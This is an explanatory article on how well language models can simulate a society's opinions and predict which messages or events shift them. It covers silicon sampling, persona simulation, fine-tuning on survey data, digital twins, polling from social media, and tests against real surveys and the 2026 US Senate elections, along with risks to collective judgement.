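# Can AI Model What Moves Whole Societies? Population-Level Susceptibility and the Risks to Collective Judgement

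## What does it mean to model a society's susceptibility?

Population-level susceptibility is how much, and in which direction, a given message or event would change the distribution of beliefs or behaviour in a whole population. The message might be a campaign advertisement or a health warning, and the event might be a bank failure or a terrorist attack. Governments, political parties, advertisers and health agencies have long wanted to know this about the people they address. They can survey people or test a message on some of them, but both take time and money. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language, seem to offer a shortcut. Their training text includes much of what people have written about politics, religion, money and one another, and a researcher can instruct a model to answer a survey as a member of the public would.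 If the answers were good enough, someone could test a message on a simulated country before showing it to anyone in the real one.

Whether a model is good enough depends on its use. It may capture a society's beliefs, meaning the levels of opinion on each question. It may capture the society's fault lines, the divisions along which beliefs, identities or loyalties differ together, so that pressure on one issue can spread to others. Or it may capture the society's triggers, the messages and events that cause a measurable shift across the population or a large group within it. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another.

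### A town of 1,000 voters

An invented town of 1,000 voters is arguing about a wind farm. If every voter answered a poll, 600 would support it and 400 would oppose it, and that split is the town's level of opinion.

The council also wants to close the high street to cars, and this plan too has 600 supporters. We can't tell from the totals whether they are the same 600 people. If views on the two plans were unrelated, 360 voters would back both, 160 would reject both and 480 would back only one. If the town had split into two camps, 600 would back both and 400 would reject both. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things go together. It would be 0 if the views were unrelated and 1 if the town had split into two camps. In this example, 480 voters back both plans, 280 reject both and 240 back only one. The correlation is 0.5, which means the town is partly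 split.

Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) argue in *Partisans without Constraint* that the alignment of people's opinions across issues matters more to a society's stability than how extreme those opinions are. People can live with a good deal of conflict when they disagree with different neighbours about different issues, because an opponent on one issue can be an ally on another. When disagreements line up across issues, people can split into two hostile blocs even if their views on each issue are moderate.

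An opponent of the wind farm prints a leaflet about turbine noise. A model is trained on the town's polls, including one which found that support for the wind farm is 40 per cent among the 500 voters who worry about noise and 80 per cent among the 500 who don't. The model treats this gap as the effect of worrying. It predicts that the leaflet will make 250 of the unworried voters worry, and that support among them will fall from 80 to 40 per cent, a loss of 100 supporters. In fact, most of the worried opponents disliked the wind farm first and took up noise as a reason afterwards, so the wind farm would lose only 20 supporters if the whole town read the leaflet.

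| | True figure | Model's figure | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: support for the wind farm | 600 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | A poll |
| Fault line: correlation between the two plans | 0.5 | 0.5 | A poll with both questions |
| Trigger: change in support if everyone read the leaflet | −20 voters | −100 voters | An experiment |

More polling of the same kind would not have fixed the model, because another town could answer every question identically and the same leaflet could still reduce support there by 200 people.

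Opinions that go together along a fault line do not necessarily change together. *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) takes up a distinction that the political scientist Philip Converse drew in 1964. Static constraint is how well one could guess a person's view on one issue from her view on another. Dynamic constraint exists when a change in one view causes a change in the other. The town's correlation of 0.5 measures only static constraint, so if the leaflet does turn some voters against the wind farm, the same voters will not necessarily turn against the car-free high street.

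### Susceptibility as a treatment effect

The standard language for such questions comes from experiments. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, building on the statistician Donald Rubin, gives each person two potential outcomes. For a voter in the town, Y(1) is the view she would hold after reading the leaflet and Y(0) the view she would hold without it. The effect of the leaflet on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can ever observe this difference, because she either reads the leaflet or she does not. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The statistical way round it gives up on the single voter and asks about the average:

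*average treatment effect = mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(0)*

That is the mean outcome if people see the message, minus the mean outcome if they do not. Counting support as 1 and opposition as 0, the town's figure is 0.58 − 0.60 = −0.02, a fall of two percentage points. (A percentage point is the plain difference between two percentages. A fall from 60 to 58 per cent is two points, although the wind farm has lost more than 3 per cent of its supporters.)

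The average effect can be measured because the two means can come from different people. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who sees the message, so the two groups differ at the outset only by luck, and any larger difference afterwards is due to the message. But luck can still hide a small effect. If 500 of the town's voters received the leaflet and 500 did not, chance alone would typically push the two groups about three points apart, which is more than the two-point effect itself. To detect an effect that small with reasonable confidence, an experimenter would need more than nine thousand people in each group. Avoiding the need to recruit so many people is a large part of the appeal of simulated respondents.

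An average effect can hide differences between groups. A message that wins over 100 voters on one side of a political split and loses 100 on the other has an average effect of zero but leaves the town more divided. Researchers call such differences effect heterogeneity, and the definition of susceptibility covers a whole distribution of beliefs to account for them. If people who read the leaflet repeat its claims to neighbours who never received it, the comparison group's beliefs shift too, and the experiment no longer measures the effect of reaching everybody.

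Events are harder still to study, because no experimenter can randomly assign a bank failure. An organisation that polls constantly can compare answers from before and after a surprise event. *counterfactual format*, a page on Coppock's website, gives the example of a pause in the use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Coppock and Green point out that a sudden event often bears on many issues at once, which makes it hard to tell which part of it changed which opinion.

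### Why a poll cannot show it

A single poll measures what people think in the world as it is, which is only one of the two potential outcomes. Pollsters have often tried to get round this by asking people directly whether something changed their views. Before Alabama's special election for the US Senate in 2017, a polling firm asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine per cent answered "more likely", and commentators were appalled. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) suggest that these voters were saying they supported Moore anyway. People who are asked how their views changed often answer with their current views instead.

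Graham and Coppock prefer to ask people for their present view, and then for the view they would have held if they had never heard the news. This is an improvement, but as they stress, it measures people's beliefs about their own susceptibility, which can be wrong. A language model trained on many polls has the same problem, because it has learned levels of opinion along with people's mistaken accounts of what moved them.

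### Good averages from poor guesses

Most worries about AI and persuasion concern a system that knows one person well enough to find the argument that will work on her. Modeling a population is a different problem, and in one respect an easier one, because errors about individuals can cancel out. Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 voters support a measure, and a model guesses each voter's view. It mistakes 200 supporters for opponents and 200 opponents for supporters. It is wrong about 400 people, but its total of 600 supporters is exactly right. A cruder model that labels everybody a supporter is also wrong about 400 people, but its errors all go in the same direction, so it overestimates support by 40 percentage points.

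A model's accuracy about individuals is therefore a bad guide to its accuracy about populations. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), a framework for judging surveys that models answer in place of people, records the argument that individual prediction should not be the central test when the aim is to describe a population. The same holds for predicting a message's effects. Someone who wants to sway an election needs to know how many voters a message will move and in which direction, but not which voters, so they don't need a profile of any individual.

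Ordinary polls depend on the same cancelling. In a random sample every member of the population has an equal, or at least a known, chance of selection, so the people who happen to lean one way tend to offset those who lean the other. For Keeter, in *Polling course overview*, an introduction to the subject from the Pew Research Center, the choice of whom to interview does more than anything else to determine a poll's accuracy. Some groups answer less often than others, and pollsters correct for this by weighting, which counts each group according to its true share of the population. Say that 400 of the town's voters are graduates, 75 per cent of whom support the wind farm, and that the other 600 split evenly. A poll of 100 that reaches 60 graduates and 40 others will put support at 65 per cent. Weighted back to 40 and 60, it gives the correct 60. (Post-stratification, a relative of this method,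 carries the idea down to many small groups.)

Researchers often state the remaining error as a root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss. Squaring makes large misses count for more. Four forecasts that each miss by 3 points have an RMSE of 3, while misses of 1, 1, 1 and 9 points, which also average 3, have an RMSE of 4.6. For a question on which the public divides 60 to 40, *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the RMSE of a random sample of 100 people at about 4.9 points. Quadrupling the sample size halves this error.

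This rule fails for simulated respondents. Real people err or differ for many different reasons, but simulated people are all the output of one model trained on one body of text, so they may all share whatever that text gets wrong about the town. If the model overrates support for the wind farm by 8 points, a simulated sample of 1,000 has an RMSE of about 8.1 points, and increasing the sample to a million only lowers it to 8. As Bang and colleagues put it, more interviews shrink a poll's random error, whereas a simulator's error on a given question is fixed.

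Zerhoudi (2026) observes in *Wrong Together* that an error which affects two levels equally cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Zerhoudi compares populations, but the same arithmetic applies to the effect of a message. A model that puts support at 68 per cent without the leaflet and 66 per cent with it has both levels wrong by 8 points and the effect exactly right. So the reverse of the town example is also possible, and a model could misjudge what a society believes while correctly predicting what would change its beliefs. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, ask both whether simulated subjects resemble the population and whether they respond to a treatment as the population does. Only a comparison with human experiments can answer the second question.

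Such comparisons can mislead because language models train on much of the public internet, including published polls and experiments, so a model may answer correctly only because the result was in its training data. An out-of-sample test avoids this problem by using outcomes that the model cannot have seen, because they were unpublished or had not yet happened when it was trained. Bang and colleagues, for instance, collected 250 questions from polls that began in October and early November 2026, after every model they tested had been trained.

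### Collective epistemics

A forecast of what would move a society is useful to anyone who wants to inform or mislead it. Both uses affect the society's collective epistemics, the processes by which it gathers and weighs information and forms shared or disputed beliefs. Juries, newspapers, laboratories and gossip are all part of these processes. Philosophers study much of this subject as social epistemology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes as the study of how people rely on one another for information and whether doing so improves their beliefs.

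A group's judgement can be much better than its members' individual judgements. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes a competition to guess the weight of an ox at an English fair, which the statistician Francis Galton reported on in 1907. Some 800 people entered and their guesses varied widely, but the middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. For yes-or-no questions, the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved a similar result, known as the jury theorem. If each member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of being right and judges independently, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows.

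Independence is the most important condition here, for the same reason that shared errors spoil a simulated poll. Dietrich and List note that real people talk to each other, read the same reports and live through the same events, so a common cause may mislead them all at once. Larger groups can still do better than small ones, but even a very large group is no longer almost certain to be right. Influence from a single source does more damage when it looks like many separate voices, because listeners give it more weight than it deserves. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn that large numbers of coordinated AI accounts could have this effect. It can also happen without anyone intending it. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that nominally independent AI agents may share models, training data and mistakes, which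 makes their agreement poor evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) judges a further report by how much it adds to the information already available, however many voices deliver it.

A society also needs a way to learn what its members think. Elections are infrequent and don't show why people voted as they did, and the people who write to politicians or march are rarely typical. Keeter argues that polls give everyone an equal voice, rich or poor, and so check anyone in power who claims to know what the public wants. Polls can do this only while people have reason to trust that the answers came from the public. If a model's guesses replace those answers, the check depends on whoever built and instructed the model, and citizens who use polls to learn what their neighbours think may be adjusting to the model's mistakes.

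## How does a language model simulate a population?

To simulate a poll, a researcher needs to know who is in the population and how likely each kind of person is to give each answer. Censuses and large surveys provide the makeup of the population. The language model has to provide the answer probabilities, and methods differ in how they extract them from the model and how much human data they add.

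### Why text carries opinion

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word or part of a word, based on the text before it. Training adjusts the model so that the words people actually wrote become more probable. A writer who has just mentioned a lifetime of voting Republican will probably finish a sentence about taxes differently from one who has just thanked her union, so using such clues improves the model's predictions. From a vast amount of text, the model learns roughly which opinions go with which backgrounds, although nobody labelled the writers.

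Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, turned this into a survey method. They argued that a language model has many slants, one for each kind of writer, rather than the single bias critics had often described, and that the right opening text can bring out any of them. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. For each participant in a US survey, they wrote a short first-person backstory with details such as ideology, party, race, sex, income and age. GPT-3 then continued the backstory with four words describing Democrats or Republicans, a task the real participants had already done. The researchers showed the lists to 2,873 people, who judged 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's lists to be written by humans. GPT-3 could therefore sound like a partisan, but that is easier than correctly estimating how many partisans are on each side of a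 question.

### Silicon sampling

Argyle and colleagues call their method silicon sampling. It rests on an identity from probability theory. If V is a vote and B is a background, then

*P(V) = the sum, over all backgrounds, of P(V | B) × P(B)*

P(B) is the share of people who have a background, and P(V | B) is the probability that someone with that background votes a certain way. A model's built-in P(B) is wrong for most purposes, because people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the public. But a researcher can discard it and take the backgrounds from a census or a good survey, so that only P(V | B) has to come from the model. The procedure has four steps:

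1. The researcher draws personas from a population table. A persona is a description of a person, such as a 70-year-old woman without a degree who votes Conservative.
2. She sends the model one persona and one question at a time, with an instruction to answer as that person.
3. She records the answer, or the probability that the model gives to each possible answer.
4. She weights each group by its share of the population and adds up.

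The last step is post-stratification. If group 1 has N₁ members and predicted support π₁, group 2 has N₂ members and predicted support π₂, and so on, then

*support in the population = (N₁π₁ + N₂π₂ + …) ÷ (N₁ + N₂ + …)*

Take the town of 1,000 voters and its wind farm, and suppose that a model has predicted support in three age groups.

| Age group | Voters | Predicted support | Predicted supporters |
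|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 300 | 70% | 210 |
| 35 to 64 | 500 | 62% | 310 |
| 65 and over | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Whole town | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |

A plain average of the three percentages would give 57.3 percent, because it would count the 200 oldest voters as heavily as the 500 in the middle group. Post-stratification corrects only for group size, so if the model is wrong about the over-65s, the total will include that error.

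The researcher also has to make many small decisions, which can matter a great deal. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of them, including which model to use, how much randomness to allow in its answers and how much demographic detail to put in the persona. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study of the European Social Survey in which adding the country's name to the persona raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03, or almost no relationship, to 0.52.

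Silicon sampling requires only a population table and access to a model, without any new respondents. Its cost depends on the number of calls to the model. Asking 100 personas 100 questions each takes 10,000 calls, many of which may add no new information.

### Asking for the percentages

The method assumes that a model answers like a person drawn at random from the group. If 70 per cent of under-35s support the wind farm, about 70 of every 100 simulated under-35s should say so. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that this assumption often fails. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A with 70 per cent probability and B with 30 per cent, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls. They also paired personas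 with real survey questions, and 57 per cent of the pairs they tested produced the same answer all 50 times.

In the town, a model that always gave each age group's most likely answer would count every voter under 65 as a supporter and everyone older as an opponent. The result would be 80 per cent support instead of 60, even if the model had learned all three group percentages correctly. Recording the model's probabilities instead of its answers does not fix this, because the probabilities also concentrate on one option.

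Jang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the later stages of training, in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. In OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage of training, the error grew with each of these later stages. That makes sense, since an assistant should usually give its best answer every time.

However, the model still contains information about how human answers are distributed. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the percentages for each of 100 survey questions in a single call, instead of simulating personas, the share of answers that would have to change to match the human distribution fell from 46 per cent to 22. This took 100 calls, compared with 10,000 for the personas.

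Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) made the same comparison for political opinion in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans, and split the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, giving 1,680 question-group pairs. For each pair, they had the smaller GPT-4o-mini answer 20 times as a member of the group, which took 33,600 queries. They also asked it directly what percentage of the group would choose each answer. They tried four wordings of this request, with one query per pair for each wording, or 6,720 queries in all.

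The direct estimate was closer to the human distribution in 77 per cent of the pairs. The role-played answers varied far too little, while the direct estimates varied slightly too much. Gong and colleagues could also predict the error of a direct estimate. A regression based on little more than the wording of the question and the group explained about half of the variation in error on new questions. Nothing similar worked for the role-played answers. A pollster could therefore use direct estimates where they are likely to be accurate and interview people for the rest. Some of the accuracy may come from memorised results, though, because the survey came out seven months before the end of the model's training data.

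Another way around the problem is to let each persona answer in its own words. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a method in which the consultancy PyMC Labs and the manufacturer Colgate-Palmolive asked simulated shoppers to write a sentence or two about a product. Software then compared the meaning of each reply with a reference statement for every point on the rating scale, and divided the reply among the points according to how closely it matched each statement. The resulting ratings covered a realistic range. This method takes as many model calls as ordinary silicon sampling, but researchers can still ask each simulated person another question.

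### The same totals from different populations

When a model estimates poll results directly, it returns a percentage for each question, with nothing to connect a person's answer on the wind farm to her answer on the car-free high street, so we can't tell from the totals whether the town has split into two camps. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers but only ten totals, so a huge number of different populations would produce identical polls.

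*Predicting Real-World Quantitative Data with Synthetic Populations*, a paper by Ventura and Rodrigues from the company Synthetic Users, treats each person as a set of probabilities, one for each answer they might give, because people asked the same thing twice do not always answer alike. A poll measures only the average of these probabilities. Suppose one town has 600 firm supporters of the wind farm and 400 firm opponents, while in another town each of the 1,000 voters has a 60 per cent chance of saying yes on any given day. Both towns poll at 60 per cent. If pollsters came back a week later, all 600 supporters in the first town would say yes again, but only about 360 people in the second would say yes both times, and about 480 would have changed their answer. Voters in the second town are probably much easier to persuade.

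Ventura and Rodrigues conclude that matching known polls is weak evidence for a simulated population, because many simulated populations will match the same polls but differ on everything else. They use "calibration" to mean agreement with the polls used to build the simulation and "prediction" to mean agreement with results left out of it, and they think a simulation should get credit only for prediction. Their company sells simulated respondents and could have set a looser standard.

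### Training on human answers

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, in this case real people's answers. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, assembled a dataset called SocSci210 from a US programme that runs experiments on nationally representative samples. An AI agent converted the files from each study into one format. The dataset has 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Each record contains a participant's demographic details, the version of the experiment they saw, the question and their answer.

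The model receives the first three items, and training adjusts it to raise the probability it gives to the fourth. The loss for each record is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer. Suppose 60 per cent of people with a certain description said yes. A model that puts 95 per cent on yes has an average loss of 1.23, while one that puts 60 per cent on yes has an average loss of 0.67, the lowest possible. So although each record holds only one person's answer, training pushes the model towards the true percentage and penalises the overconfidence that Jang and colleagues found.

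Kolluri and colleagues trained two fairly small open models. On experiments neither had seen, training brought the larger model's predicted distributions 26 per cent closer to the human ones, and they were 13 per cent closer than GPT-4o's. They also tried training the model to prefer the right answer in a pair for a given person or situation. This method was better at predicting individual answers but worse at matching distributions, so the best training depends on whether the aim is to describe a person or a population.

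Fine-tuning requires a model whose weights the researcher can change, suitable hardware and, most importantly, past answers from people. Answers from the same study help but aren't essential. When the training data included some versions of an experiment, predictions for the remaining versions improved by 71 per cent. The SocSci210 dataset includes only questions that people could answer on a scale or with a yes or no. Kolluri and colleagues have released it with the trained models, so others can build on them at little cost.

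Fine-tuning can also restore the links between a person's answers. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, train two models. The first learns how often people give each answer to each question. The second learns from whole questionnaires to predict each answer from the same person's earlier ones, and it generates 16 candidate questionnaires for each simulated respondent. A final step weights the questionnaires so that their answer frequencies match the first model's. This step preserves the links between answers because it doesn't change any answers within a questionnaire.

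Huang and colleagues tested this on questions about personal values from the European Social Survey, in countries left out of the training data. Their error measure is zero when two distributions are identical. With one of their two base models, ordinary fine-tuning on single questions had an error of 0.014 on individual questions and 0.039 on sets of related questions. The combined method had the same error on individual questions but reduced the error on related sets to 0.009.

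### Agents and digital twins

The links between answers can also come from real people. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from detailed data about one person. The best-known large-scale attempt to build them is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 US adults to match the country on age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each participant, asking about their life story and views on society and following up on their answers. Participants spoke about 6,500 words each on average. They also filled in the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

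To simulate a participant, Park and colleagues put her data into the model's prompt, told the model to imitate her, and asked it questions whose answers they had held back. They compared five kinds of data. The latest version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, and these are its results on the General Social Survey:

| What the model received | Answers it matched |
|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
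| A paragraph the person wrote about herself | 59.7% |
| Her answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Her interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| *The same person, two weeks later* | *79.5%* |

Picking the most common answer to every question, without a model, would have matched 59.3 per cent. The demographic details usually used to build a persona therefore gave the model almost no information about the individual.

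The paper's first version, which used an older model, became known for an 85 per cent figure. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) explains that this is the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency, not the share of answers the agents got right. The same calculation for the interviews in the new version, 69.4 divided by 79.5, gives about 87 per cent.

Interviews help partly because people mention so much in passing. The transcripts contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it in about four more. Most of the two hours was unnecessary, since a random fifth of the transcript still gave 67.1 per cent. But richer data did nothing for the economic games, where the agents behaved more rationally than people do, and good twins did not add up to a good sample. The combined twins' answers still varied less than the participants' did, and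 they exaggerated the effects of the experiments by a factor of about five. (Twins built from demographic details exaggerated them by a factor of about eight.)

Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in all. Spending that much makes sense only if the twins will answer many later questions. Several of the researchers have since founded, or now hold shares in, companies that simulate people, but they designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed.

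In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 28 answers from each respondent to a Taiwanese election survey and had them predict 14 others. The best model, with no training on the survey, was right 52 per cent of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 47 per cent, and a conventional statistical model trained on about 960 of the respondents scored 58 per cent. The prompts also included the distribution of answers across the whole population, so the study tested whether the models could predict who held each view, not how many people held it.

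Companies already sell digital twins as a replacement for polls. The survey firm Verasight, which has an interest in the result, tested several of the industry's approaches. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports four experiments and answers the question in its title: "Not in any way we've tried." Some researchers go further and let agents talk to one another in a simulated society, which raises separate problems.

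### Reading opinions out of social media

All these methods have trouble capturing responses to recent events, because a model's training ends on some date and interviews become outdated. People post their opinions every day, so Cerina and Duch (2026), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, use a language model to read those posts instead of generating what people might say. They collected posts that mentioned Trump or Biden before the 2020 US election and gave GPT-3.5 the profile and recent posts of each account they sampled. The model picked the most likely category for each writer's age, sex, ethnicity, income, education, past vote and choice in 2020. The output looks like survey data, with one row per person.

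People who post about politics are not typical, so the next step is post-stratification, which weights each group by its share of the population. Weighting by age alone would be simple, but adding more characteristics makes the groups tiny. *Ethical acceptability of human challenge trials*, a survey of American opinion on deliberately infecting volunteers for research, adjusts for six: age, sex, education, income, race and party. Its categories make 3,600 combinations, and a normal sample would include nobody from many of them. Multilevel regression estimates how each characteristic relates to opinion across the whole sample, then uses the results to estimate opinion in groups with few or no respondents. Pollsters call the combination of multilevel regression and post-stratification MRP. The population table that Cerina and Duch use has 117,844 groups.

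This still assumes that the people who post resemble the silent members of their own group. If 85 per cent of under-35s who post about the wind farm support it, but only 70 per cent of all under-35s do, weighting by age cannot correct the difference. Cerina and Duch call this online selection, meaning that whether someone appears in the data depends on the opinion being measured. They add a term to the regression to correct for how over-represented each choice is in the sample. In their simulations, ordinary MRP could fail badly on such data, while the corrected version did about as well as it would have with a random sample.

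The labels are a weak point, because an account in the wrong group gets the wrong weight. GPT-3.5 would put 590 more of every 1,000 people in the top income bracket than human readers of the same accounts would, and 183 more among college graduates. Nobody knows the accounts' true details, so the human readers may be wrong too. Cerina and Duch nevertheless report state estimates for the 2020 election about as accurate as those of leading poll aggregators, though they tested their method after the result was known. In 2024 they published estimates before the vote, and in *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* they judged the first of these broadly interchangeable with those of other pollsters.

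The method is cheap for anyone with access to the posts. In a 2023 draft, Cerina and Duch put the cost of labelling an account at less than one cent, compared with $1.50 for a human reader and more than $70 per respondent to the American National Election Studies, a leading academic survey.

### Adding a small human sample

A researcher who can afford to survey some real people can use their answers to correct a simulation, a technique known as prediction-powered inference. For example, a model might predict that 68 per cent of the whole town supports the wind farm, and 69 per cent of a random sample of 100 voters. If the survey finds that only 61 per cent of the sample support it, the researcher subtracts the 8-point error from the prediction for the town and reports 60 per cent. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) extends the technique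 to experiments. It shows that the corrected estimate of a treatment effect is right on average even when the model is biased, and is more precise when the model's predictions are good.

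## How well do models reproduce what a society believes?

Early optimism about simulated respondents owed much to one result. In the study that introduced silicon sampling, published in a journal in 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 backstories for thousands of participants in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and had it predict how each person voted. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, a more recent test of the method, reports that the predictions matched the participants' own choices 90 per cent of the time.

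The backstories included each participant's party and ideology, which in the United States largely predict how a person votes. Suppose that 90 of every 100 voters lean towards one of the two main parties, and that 95 per cent of those vote for its candidate. Someone who guesses that every partisan votes for their own party, and tosses a coin for the other ten voters, will be right about 90 people without any AI. And if the 10 per cent of predictions that GPT-3 got wrong all favoured the same candidate, it would overstate that candidate's share by 10 points.

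GPT-3's training data may also have included the outcomes of some of these elections, since people had written a great deal about the 2012 and 2016 results before the model was released.

### Memory and inference

A model can get a published result right by inferring it from people's circumstances or by repeating it from its training data. If the local newspaper had printed the wind farm poll, a model trained on that article could answer "60 per cent" without using any information about the town's voters. Memorised answers can therefore score as well as inferred ones on a backtest, which is a test on past outcomes.

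*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) simulated the Czech parliamentary election of 2021. The average error of OpenAI's GPT-4o models was within the range of errors in late polls by major Czech agencies. Unlike the agencies, however, the models may have had access to the result through their training data, since it had been public for more than two years when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

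Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, tested how much simulated people contribute by comparing their answers with estimates made without them. On three American and German survey questions that allowed more than one answer, panels of up to 500 personas missed the published percentages by an average of 12.4 points. Some common answers never appeared. With two of the five models, nobody in the simulated American panel had visited an emergency room, although 22 per cent of real respondents had. Doudkin also asked the same models directly what share of the population would choose each answer. These direct estimates missed by 6.3 points and were closer than the panels in all nine comparisons. Asking each persona for probabilities instead of choices reduced the average error to 5.3 points, but the direct estimates show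 that a model can match a published survey without simulating anyone.

Doudkin then calculated previously unpublished results for three narrow demographic groups. Neither method beat copying the national percentages, which missed by 7.0 points. The direct question missed by 7.5 and the better version of the panels by about 7.7. However, small groups may be harder for models to predict than whole nations even when memory plays no part, so this test can't separate the effect of memory from that of group size. An out-of-sample test on a whole population avoids this problem.

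### The 2026 Senate elections

Verasight ran such a test on 14 competitive US Senate races in November 2026. It drew 1,000 personas per state from a population table with 21 million groups, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and the Pew Research Center's 2026 figures for party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimated how likely each persona was to vote each way. Verasight froze its forecasts five weeks before election day, then compared them and that day's polling averages with the preliminary returns.

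| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of the margin between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards the Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

These are errors in the margin, which are about twice as large as errors in either candidate's share because a voter who switches sides lowers one share and raises the other. The simulation's estimate of a candidate's share was typically off by about 4 points. That is respectable for a method that didn't involve asking anyone about the races, although some of the accuracy must come from the adjustment to 2024, since a state's last vote is a good guide to its next one.

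The polls did better on all three measures, but they picked only one more winner, and 14 races are too few to measure RMSE precisely. If the misses were independent and normally distributed, luck alone would typically shift the simulation's RMSE by about 1.6 points and the polls' by about 1.2, so a gap of 1.9 points would be unremarkable even if the two methods were equally good. But the misses were not independent. Both methods faced the same races and tended to err in the same direction, which probably makes the comparison more reliable than this calculation suggests. Still, all 14 races took place on the same day in the same national mood, so they are a poor guide to how the methods would compare in another year.

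Most of the gap comes from the lean. The square of the RMSE equals the square of the lean plus the square of the spread around it, so one can work out what error would remain if each method had been right on average. It is 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. Morris (2026), in *The Senate is one ordinary polling miss from a blowout*, puts a typical nationwide miss in Senate polling at 3.7 points. By that standard the polls had an ordinary year, and the simulation's lean was about half as large again as a normal polling miss. (Morris is also one of the three authors of Verasight's report.)

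Pollsters can also keep interviewing until the end of a campaign. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared the final polls of five organisations with the results of six Senate races that forecasters had rated toss-ups. The average error on the margin ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. These are simple averages from fewer races, so they aren't directly comparable with Verasight's figures. They do suggest that the choice of pollster can matter more than the choice between an average poll and a simulation.

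The Senate test is good evidence against the claim that simulations already beat polls. It is much less certain how far they fall short, or in which direction the next one will err. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) simulated the same year's elections to the House of Representatives, using personas with biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read. These personas gave the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas with only demographic details leaned less towards the Democrats. Verasight's simulation was too favourable to the Republicans, while this one was too favourable to the Democrats, at least compared with the polls, and users cannot correct for a bias whose direction changes with the design of the personas.

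### Questions that party does not answer

Verasight points out that elections are arguably the best case for simulated respondents, because how people vote depends so much on their party. Even there, its simulation did worst with young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

Earlier in 2026, Morris and colleagues had tried the method on a wider range of questions. They took 1,000 people from census records and used about 15,000 of Verasight's interviews to predict each person's political attitudes. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 estimate how likely each person was to give each answer to 16 questions, and compared the totals with real survey results.

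| Question | Average miss (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Which party to vote for in Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |
| *All 16 questions* | *6.6* |

On the first two questions, the simulation was about as accurate as a repeat poll of 1,000 people would be. Party, ideology and past vote together account for more than 95 per cent of the variation in those answers. Pollsters also ask both questions constantly, so the model had plenty of text to learn from. It had no text about the US operation in Venezuela, which took place after the model was trained.

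Simulations were less accurate on other subjects. In an earlier experiment, Morris and colleagues used an older model to simulate opinion on limiting local zoning rules to allow more homes, and the model put the wrong side ahead. In another, the simulated results for 52 questions, mostly on non-political subjects such as health care and technology, were off by 14.5 points on average.

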